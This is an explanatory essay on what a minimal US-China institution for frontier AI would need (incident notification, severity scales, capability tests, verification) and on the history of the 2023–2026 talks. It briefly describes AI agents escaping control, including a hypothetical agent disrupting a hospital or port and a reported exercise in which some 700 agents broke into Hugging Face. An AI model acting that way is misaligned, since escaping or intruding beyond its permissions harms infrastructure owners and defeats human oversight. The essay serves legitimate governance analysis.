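# A minimally viable global institution for frontier AI, and whether US-China talks could seed it

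## What a minimally viable institution would be, and why the question arose in 2026

A minimally viable institution for frontier AI is the smallest international body that could reduce a risk no state can reduce alone. "Frontier AI" means the most capable AI systems at a given time. The risks cross borders. For example, a model might help a small group make a biological weapon, or a software agent might escape its developer's control and shut down a hospital in another country. A government can regulate the companies on its own territory, but it has little say over the models that foreign companies build.

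The phrase "minimally viable institution" adapts one in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. The center's analysts hope that the AI talks between the United States and China will push both governments to build authority over the technology at home, and will eventually form the foundation of a global organization able to run "a minimally viable AI governance framework".

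Before 2026 the US and Chinese governments had held only one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, announced a model called Mythos and said it would destabilize cybersecurity too much to release publicly, according to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the talks. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed the matter at summits in May, September and November. Since September the White House has called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue (SI Dialogue), as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026); Chinese officials still use the term "AI". After the November summit Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI.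 According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), as of 21 November neither government had given details of the guardrails or a timetable for negotiating them.

### Terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. People who write rules have tried to define the frontier in two ways, by the computation used to train a model and by what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that computers perform during training. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) adopts that figure as one of two tests, either of which is enough. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead uses capability, sets no fixed computation threshold, and includes the agents and robots that run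 on such models. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI only as "particularly capable general-purpose AI".

Whether to define frontier models by computation or by capability matters to diplomats because an agreement has to specify which models it covers. A regulator can estimate computation from the number of chips and the length of the training run, but a capability definition works only for a government that can test the finished model or trusts someone else's tests. The US government chose a capability definition in an executive order of June 2026, which uses a classified benchmark of cyber skills to determine what counts as a "covered frontier model". Chinese officials cannot inspect a classified American benchmark, so the two governments could hardly adopt it as their common definition.

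Model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, especially where it could cause serious harm. Evaluators might check whether a model can find unknown security flaws in widely used software, or whether it gives a novice working instructions for making a pathogen. They can do this before or after the developer releases the model.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm through accident, loss of control or misuse. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes one from 2026, in which nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that she sorts incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. A government affected by an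 incident would badly want to know which kind it was. The notification threshold is the agreed level of seriousness at which one government must tell another about an incident.

Evaluation and incident reporting serve different purposes. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, which summarises the international safety report, lists capability evaluations as a way to assess dangerous behaviour and incident reports as a way to gather more evidence. An evaluator can miss a danger that appears only once thousands of people are using the model.

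Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word more narrowly within the AI industry, for checking a developer's claims about its systems, and distinguishes this from evaluating the systems against a standard. It argues that auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information for both. A company can grant that access under contract, but a rival government has strong reasons to refuse it because it would expose trade secrets and perhaps military secrets.

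The November summit produced an understanding without verification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Outside observers cannot judge compliance until the two governments say which decisions the understanding covers.

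A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as exchanging information, that lowers the risk of the two sides misreading each other without restricting either side's forces or technology. Bessent described the SI Dialogue largely in these terms on 10 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and open a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Such measures need less verification than limits on technology, although a government could still keep quiet about an incident that embarrassed it.

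Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, as in Geneva in 2024. Track 2 talks are between private experts only. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Western scientists have signed joint statements on limits that AI developers should not cross. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. Only officials can commit a government, but the people who attend Track 2 talks have much of the technical knowledge.

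### The proposition

Asia Society's analysts expect a loose arrangement over one to two years, not a single arms-control treaty. It might include channels between technical bodies, political oversight by security and diplomatic offices, and confidence-building measures on risks that both sides already recognize, with cybersecurity and biological misuse as the minimum. The analysts also hope for a global organization, but they mention it as an ideal in only one sentence of their briefing and do not describe the steps towards it.

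The proposition combines three claims: governments have to build authority at home before they can keep promises abroad, two states can start without the rest, and other states can follow. The third step, called widening here, happens when an arrangement between two states gains other members, a common text or a permanent staff. Any of the three claims could be true while the others are false. For instance, Washington and Beijing might build strong agencies and a working channel but never admit anyone else.

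### Authority at home

The case for putting domestic authority first rests on what the analysts call the expertise-authority gap, in which the offices that can test models are not the ones with power over them. Suppose the two governments agreed to delay any model able to attack power grids until its developer had added safeguards. Each government would then have to perform what the analysts count as five functions: testing the model (technical evaluation), judging what the result meant for national security (national-security review), weighing the cost to the industry (industrial policy), dealing with the other government (diplomacy), and getting a decision from a leader who could enforce it (political authorization).

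No single institution in either country holds all five. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies and cannot stop a release. The US security agencies have more authority, but they were not designed for model testing. In China, several ministries and security organs share the responsibility. China's closest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which is a network of Chinese institutions, not a government agency. CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several of its members do.

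It is less clear that one office must hold all five. In most fields, governments spread responsibilities like these across several ministries and still sign agreements and keep them. The analysts sometimes write as if a single owner were missing, and sometimes as if an "architecture" connecting the offices were. They need only the weaker claim, that some office must be able to call on the testers, settle disputes among the ministries and answer the other government with a commitment that holds.

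The analysts present the gap as one constraint alongside mistrust, and they call their causal claim "deliberately bounded". They still consider strategic competition fundamental, and use bureaucratic fragmentation to explain why moments of political will produce so little. This restraint is wise, because their main example has more than one plausible explanation. They say the Geneva channel ended primarily because it was staffed by generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials, without institutions that had technical capacity and authority over frontier models. But people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, added that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and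 that they had not seemed interested. Better testing offices might not have solved either problem.

The argument is also circular, because weak authority at home holds the dialogue back, yet the analysts hope the dialogue will lead both governments to strengthen that authority. An early, modest commitment could resolve this if it creates the need for an office to carry it out. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant and an honorary fellow of the same center, gave VOA an example. To run a channel for incident alerts, he said, each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A promise to send alerts would therefore give officials in both capitals a reason to build the reporting system, though whether they would act on it has to be judged from evidence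 in other fields.

### Two states first, others later

The institution would start with the United States and China because so much of the frontier lies within their borders. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), who searched more than 40 American and Chinese policy and corporate documents for common ground, call cooperation between the two countries crucial for effective global AI governance. ChinaFile's editors cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a narrow American lead over Chinese companies at the frontier, and add that US companies still dominate the production of advanced AI chips. The gap in company valuations is much wider. In May 2026 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI was worth about $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese companies $20 billion. Valuations don't measure computing power, but these suggest concentration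 in one country more than in two. One ChinaFile contributor thinks the gap in capability is widening. If that is right, American domestic law would cover more of the danger and a bilateral agreement would add less, though Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Other critics object to any central institution. Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged the problems too varied, and the geopolitics too complicated, for any one global body, and reported that many people expected overlapping institutions instead. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, prefers a distributed network with as many participants as an effective outcome requires. Both arguments are stronger against a single world agency than against starting with two governments.

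Widening has opponents in both founding governments. According to the website Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation at Geneva insisted on the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and objected to frameworks dominated by small circles. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported in November 2026. Each government has also been gathering its own partners. The Standard's November 2026 editorial *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* counted 26 signatories to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, and 37 members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July. Kazakhstan is in both, so the two groups are not mutually exclusive.

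Countries other than the US and China may also want a fairer share of AI's benefits, which a safety agreement between the two would not offer. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) starts from the same concentration of computing power, data and talent but recommends nearly the opposite, a single framework with annexes for governments to negotiate through the UN. The first concern it raises is that the benefits of AI will remain unequally distributed. A body that dealt only with catastrophic risk would not address that concern, and poorer states might see little reason to join.

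### Five questions

The SI Dialogue is too new to settle any of this. Earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, banking and climate policy that began with two powers have longer records. The same five questions apply to them and to the AI talks.

1. What did the first parties agree? People close to the subject still differ over what the AI talks should aim for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities, whereas Triolo has in mind a mechanism for managing crises. An institution that enforces limits needs far more power than one that passes on warnings.

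2. Who at home could carry it out? The expertise-authority gap predicts that agreements last when some office could both judge the technology and act on the judgement, and that they fade when no office could. A durable agreement without any such office would count against the theory.

3. How did anyone check compliance? Some agreements have inspectors, while others rely on each government's own intelligence or on reports that nobody audits.

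4. How did others join? They may have signed the original text, negotiated a new one, or copied the rules without joining anything. It also matters whether they had a say in the terms, and whether the founders offered them something in return or put them under pressure.

5. What kept the arrangement alive, or broke it? The leadership of US agencies turns over with each new administration, and the Geneva channel ended at the first such change. A permanent staff or a treaty might carry an agreement through a change of that kind, and so might a standing interest that both governments share whoever is in office.

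## What the institution would have to do

People have proposed many jobs for an international AI body. Removing these jobs one at a time shows which ones the smallest useful body would need. If the remaining jobs would still reduce a risk that no state can reduce alone, the removed job can wait.

### Eight possible functions

Suppose an American company's software agent escapes from a test and stops a Chinese port from booking ships for an hour. Without common definitions and a severity scale, neither government could say whether an agreement to report serious incidents covered the event. The institution would need the scale from the start, but it could be short, with a few grades of harm and examples of each. The two governments would not need to agree on what a frontier model is, because the grade would depend on what happened and not on how much computation was used to train the model.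 Chinese officials could build on version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025. It introduces a system for grading risks, according to Asia Society's analysts.

Incident notification is the job that most clearly requires two governments. When an AI agent running in one country causes harm in another, the logs and the developer are in the first country. Officials in the second can see only the damage and may mistake an accident for an attack. Domestic regulation cannot give them the missing information, so notification cannot wait either.

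The government receiving an alert would also need a way to check it. If Beijing told Washington that an agent had got loose by accident, American officials would want evidence before they relaxed. Technical staff on both sides would have to start a joint assessment at once, answering each other's questions within hours and perhaps sharing logs. A standing panel of scientists could come later. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. They concede that it might not build consensus effectively, and that fast technical change may call for nimbler advisers. They note that one assessment by the climate panel took 234 scientists from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers.

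Notification works only after something has gone wrong, which is too late for a pathogen. To warn each other earlier, the governments would need tests of dangerous capabilities whose results both could interpret. If a Chinese laboratory said that its new open-weight model gave no useful help with biological weapons, American officials could not judge the claim without knowing how the model was tested. Each government could test its own companies' models by an agreed method and share the results. Testing the other side's models directly would be harder to arrange. Chinese researchers have argued that meaningful safety assessment requires access to the systems, but according to Asia Society, people in Washington can easily read this as pressure for access to American technology. Even the test method can be sensitive, as with the classified American benchmark of cyber skills, so most shared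 tests could wait. The governments could begin with weapons of mass destruction, which Asia Society's analysts think may be the easiest subject to make early progress on because neither side wants these capabilities to reach third parties.

Whether binding limits can wait depends on which danger the institution is meant to address. A government that finds terrorists using its companies' models has its own reasons to intervene, whatever its rival does. A narrow agreement might help prevent such misuse, and a ChinaFile contributor suggests screening synthetic DNA or putting safeguards on models. But if the danger is the race to build ever more capable systems, a government that holds back alone may give its rival the lead. Without a binding limit, the institution would do little to slow the race.

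An agreement to limit the AI race would need verification from the first day, because each side would gain by cheating. An agreement to notify other countries of incidents would need much less, because the victims of an incident that crosses a border can often tell that something happened even if nobody notifies them, although a near miss inside a laboratory has no victims to notice it. An institution that starts with notification can therefore add verification later, but research on verification has to start now because much of the equipment does not exist yet.

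The power to order a pause would matter if a test showed that a model was dangerous and its developer wanted to release it anyway. Without that power, the test result would go to a government that might do nothing. But Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to let an international official halt their leading companies, and a domestic regulator could do the same job. Researchers have mostly left this question open. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) both list an institution's core powers and its response to violations as subjects for future work. The institution can start without the power to order a pause, provided that each government has that power at home.

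Sharing the benefits of AI would do little for the two founders, which already have the technology, but other countries may not join unless they receive a share. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to AI or computing power to states that take part. The founders could postpone this until they want more members, but Ho and colleagues also warn that a club of like-minded states, while it decides more easily, may find it harder to enlist others later.

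### The minimum

Four functions remain, all in reduced form. The institution would:

- keep a short set of definitions with a severity scale;
- oblige each government to notify the other of incidents above an agreed grade;
- require technical staff to answer questions after an alert;
- maintain one common method for testing whether models help people to make weapons of mass destruction.

Two national offices and a regular meeting could do this without a headquarters, while laboratories in both countries worked on verification. This minimum is an inference from how the functions depend on one another. None of the blueprints discussed below proposes exactly this combination.

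The institution would help most with accidents that look like attacks, and somewhat with misuse by terrorists. It would do almost nothing about a race in which both governments understood the danger and kept racing. Anyone who considers the race the main danger should reject this minimal design and start with limits and verification.

### Common ground on paper

Common definitions and tests depend on people in the two countries worrying about similar things. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 44 documents (30 Chinese and 14 American) collected in April 2024. They took government documents from the Digital Policy Alert database and from a report by Concordia AI, an organization that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers. They added companies' white papers and model release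 papers. Most of the documents dated from 2023 or later. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what officials and companies told domestic audiences. They also excluded provincial and state policies, think-tank reports and court decisions.

Researchers fluent in both languages then read the documents line by line and extracted 430 passages, which they sorted by type of risk and approach to governance. They adapted their categories from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI rules. Two of the researchers separately rated the overlap in each category and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not formally measure how closely their ratings agreed, so another team might have made some of these judgments differently.

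| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; external auditing; licensing and registration; watermarking |
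| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

These results are a problem for a minimal institution. Overlap was strong on ordinary product quality, where an international safety body has least to add, but only moderate on dangerous capabilities and evaluations. It was weak on disclosing information, which notification depends on, and on controlling inputs such as computing power, which a limit on training would require.

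A "moderate" rating could also reflect quite different ideas of what a test is for. A benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute checked whether a model produced forbidden content, and listed hazardous chemicals under content security, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet. A model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other, so two governments exchanging scores might badly mislead each other.

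The Chinese and American positions have both changed since the study. A later draft of one Chinese standard dropped an earlier draft's mention of using AI to create chemical or biological weapons. But version 2.0 of China's Safety Governance Framework explicitly covers such misuse, along with loss of control, according to Asia Society. Trump has rescinded the Biden order, which supplied much of the study's evidence.

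Even up-to-date documents could not show whether an official would share an embarrassing test result. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not capture how governments implement their policies, and that the subjects where the two governments have common ground are not necessarily those where talks would be most valuable. They still recommend that the governments discuss evaluations of capabilities relevant to national security and ways to keep advanced AI from dangerous non-state groups, both of which fit the institution's minimum role.

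### Larger blueprints

Published blueprints differ mainly in what would make countries cooperate. The smallest rely on discussion and expertise. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes an organization that would begin as a focal point for policy debates and take on more regulation as international support grew. Ho and colleagues describe a Commission on Frontier AI that would publish assessments. They also describe an AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models, and a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would acquire or develop AI for countries the market serves badly. The Collaborative would have a security problem, because a system capable enough to be worth sharing may also be dangerous if misused.

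Ho and colleagues' fourth model, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor compliance. Monitoring could mean self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, reviews of each country's regulation, or inspections of large data centres. They note that more intrusive monitoring may make consensus harder to reach. They also map each function to the problems it addresses, and find that monitoring and control of inputs help to manage geopolitical rivalry but setting standards does not. This is a problem for anyone who wants a small body.

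*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Member states could at first let the agency check compliance remotely using cryptography, and later admit its auditors to their data centres. The agency would harmonize national regulatory systems, so it depends on governments having already built them.

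*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to enforce the rules. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. A country would not be certified if its regulations were too lax or it failed to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting specialized chips to it. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major players could start the regime and that the trade rules would draw others in.

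Trade restrictions are attractive because each member only has to control its own borders. They would work better against a small exporter than against a founding member. If China lost its certificate, American officials would have to turn away any Chinese product with AI somewhere in its supply chain, so they might prefer to overlook China's failure to comply. The scheme also doesn't cover systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

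By far the most demanding blueprint comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that regards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers can make it safe. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some released models already exceed the treaty's limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the estimate the MIRI researchers use.

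Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could amend the treaty only by consensus. A technical body would coordinate verification and test AI models. Members could impose sanctions on countries that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack their projects.

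The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine a limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without approval.

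*Beyond Rivalry*, by Alvin Graylin, a senior fellow at Asia Society's China center, covers more subjects. Asia Society's briefing describes it as a framework for cooperation on runaway AI, excessive investment, model bias, economic instability and geopolitical equity. A broad agenda gives negotiators more to trade but also more issues on which talks could stall.

### How anyone could check

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research, governments would need to know where the chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do in order to police limits on AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four steps. One of its examples is a rule requiring developers to test a future frontier model for whether it increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable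 risk before deploying it widely.

An inspector would first verify that the model a developer hands over is the one it trained, since a harmless substitute would pass any test, and then confirm that the test results are genuine. These two checks cover only what the developer has declared, so the inspector would next account for the rest of the work in known data centres, in case one of them had trained a second model. Finally, the inspector would look for hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

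Baker and colleagues describe six methods, any one of which could in principle verify compliance if governments implemented it fully. How each method works determines what it would expose.

| Method | How it works | Readiness | What it could expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a non-public channel | Ready to use | Whatever the employee knows |
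| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Working practices, and the identities of key staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | Possible without the other side's consent | Potentially any secret, including unrelated ones |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | Needs new devices and analysis tools | Models, code and data, if the confidential analysis failed |
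| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power use, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Needs sensors, tamper-proofing and trusted computers | Activity levels, and the code and data in the rerun parts |
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Needs secure designs, and perhaps new chips | The most detailed record of what the chips did |

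Only the methods that rely on people are close to ready, and nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Employees of a secret government project might stay silent out of loyalty or fear, or lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the devices and chip features until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

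Satellites and power records could supplement these methods today. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100s usually have visible electrical substations and give off distinctive heat, according to Scher and colleagues. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw seven megawatts before cooling. Smaller sites are harder to find. The MIRI researchers calculate that 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, but they rate satellites as only somewhat useful for finding a group that size. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, so any count based on official sales would miss many chips.

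A looser limit would be much easier to check. If the governments set it at 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's order required developers to report general-purpose models, 1,000 H100s would take more than three years to reach it and 10,000 would take about four months. Inspectors could concentrate on sites that satellites can see. But it would permit more dangerous models, and better algorithms would weaken it every year.

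Secrecy is a harder obstacle than detection. Ideally, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, verification would show one party that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. Its researchers note that a method that works for road-traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, examines how governments could verify several kinds of agreement. According to IAPS, a think tank whose researchers contributed, the paper makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that its conclusions are more robust.

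Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that with such tools, both countries could slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. Both arguments depend on tools that engineers have yet to finish, and the missing hardware listed by Baker and colleagues suggests that governments could not rely on them for an agreement signed this year.

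The two governments would also have to trust the equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a domestic regulator and a treaty inspector need substantially different things from hardware. A regulator can rely on a domestic supplier and order companies to use chips with certain security features. Under a treaty, Chinese inspectors would have to trust features that Nvidia designed, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's.

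### Whether a small body is worth having

The MIRI researchers would object that a body for sharing warnings does not address the main danger. If anyone who builds superintelligence endangers everyone, partial restraint only changes who builds it. They estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next contender would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The researchers also reject voluntary disclosure of chips, because each government would assume that the other was hiding some.

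A small body could even do harm. Politicians could point to it as proof of action while the companies carried on as before. Critics expect Beijing to steer new talks toward export controls, as it reportedly did in Geneva, and a ChinaFile contributor thinks they may be right. Scher and colleagues expect that the longer governments delay, the more chips will spread and the more likely secret state facilities will become. So a modest agreement that took up five years of diplomatic effort might make a strong one harder to verify.

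Supporters of a small start reply that a strong institution would never get started. The MIRI researchers concede this for the present, writing that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They outline what they call a hypothetical path to their treaty, and its early stages closely resemble the minimal institution. The two leaders would issue a joint declaration, and their governments would share some information. Later, the governments would open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, make confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential systems, and give notice of major training runs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* also proposes a modest start, while holding that strong oversight and enforcement will probably be indispensable in the long run.

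Experience with verification supports the case for starting small. Ho and colleagues write that negotiations over verification are always fraught, as with chemical weapons, and often fail, as with biological weapons. Governments that insisted on settling verification first could spend years without a working phone line between them.

A strong body cannot start now, but that is no evidence that a weak one will grow. In the third stage of MIRI's hypothetical path, governments move from voluntary disclosure to negotiating a ban on large training runs, the consolidation of chips in monitored facilities, and restrictions on research. Nothing in the earlier stages would force either government to go that far, but a shock might. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that severe threats can bring deep and fairly quick cooperation, even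 between rivals.

After a shock, governments have to work with whatever they prepared beforehand. If American and Chinese officials already had a tested channel, a common severity scale and some proven verification devices, they could turn their alarm into an agreement within months, instead of spending those months working out whom to call and which instruments to trust. Even someone who thinks the race is the main danger therefore has a good reason to support building a small body, as long as the two governments also fund the verification research that a larger one would need. They could try out network taps at one data centre in each country without accepting any limit on their companies. If they refused even that, it would be fair to conclude that they did not intend the body to grow.

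## The US-China AI talks from 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI at five summits since November 2023, and officials have met to discuss it at least twice between summits. The two governments have agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons and promised to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They have therefore promised one of the minimal institution's four functions, incident notification. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expects an exchange of testing practices, which would be a start on a second function.

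### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The talks go back to a November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, where President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel and authorized talks for the following year.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese delegation. The science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator supported it, but the agencies that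 usually negotiate on technical AI governance did not lead.

According to Geopolitechs, Beijing saw AI as another subject on which cooperation could steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing its risks. If so, a calm meeting was itself a modest success for Beijing, but the Americans needed answers about the risks.

The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no project. In their separate accounts, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions, including export controls on AI chips. Both expressed interest in continuing the talks.

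Biden and Xi met for the last time in November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". This wording would let a military use AI to detect a missile launch, or to rank the options put to a president, as long as a person decided whether to fire. The Los Angeles Times describes the statement more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

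The Lima understanding has no provision for checking compliance, and both governments probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since few leaders would want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, still valued it as "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. The incoming Trump team let the dialogue lapse. For more than a year afterwards, the two governments' dealings over AI were mostly about chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs.

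### Why Geneva produced so little

The make-up of the Chinese delegation supports Asia Society's view that the Geneva talks failed mainly for lack of technical authority. A regional department of the Foreign Ministry could hardly have negotiated common tests for dangerous models. But the American delegation included specialists, and several Chinese ministries with technical staff took part. Beijing could have asked those ministries to prepare answers to American concerns if it had wanted to.

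Sullivan thinks it did not want to. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". If he is right, better-informed delegations would have made little difference. He also says the Chinese found talk of losing control of AI rather abstract, because they were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, was close. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agrees that Beijing has other priorities. He says the Chinese believe in "multiple races" and care most about spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy.

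Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is so indifferent to AGI. He argues that Chinese companies are behind because they lack computing power, and that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories have openly said so. If he is right, the Chinese delegates raised export controls to ask for what they most needed from the Americans, not to change the subject, and they had no reason to discuss runaway AI without getting something in return.

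The Lima statement helps to distinguish between these explanations. It came only six months after Geneva, under the same two leaders, and did not require an office able to test models. This suggests that a lack of technical authority holds up agreements on tests and thresholds but does not prevent a statement of principle. The Lima statement also counts against a sweeping version of Sullivan's argument, because Beijing accepted a limit that the US backed. However, that limit applied equally to both countries and did not restrict China's AI industry.

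The dispute over chips cannot be a sufficient explanation either, because China returned to the talks in 2026 while American export controls were still in force. The dispute can still take up a meeting, as it reportedly did at Geneva.

Suspicion and chips best explain why the Geneva talks achieved little. The change of president when Trump took office, rather than any of these arguments, explains why there was no second round. Lack of authority would have become the main obstacle only if the delegations had got as far as negotiating tests.

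### The revival under Trump

In May 2026, with President Trump about to visit Beijing, a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel with China on AI, like those the two countries had in other fields, but that its form was "yet to be determined". Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model had changed minds in the administration, but not throughout Washington. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. A month earlier, the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them.

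On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Beijing summit to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet made a formal announcement. Trump told Fox News that he had discussed guardrails with Xi, but that it was "a little hard" to impose them while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two governments would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state groups. This would require little restraint from either government, which may explain why Bessent began there.

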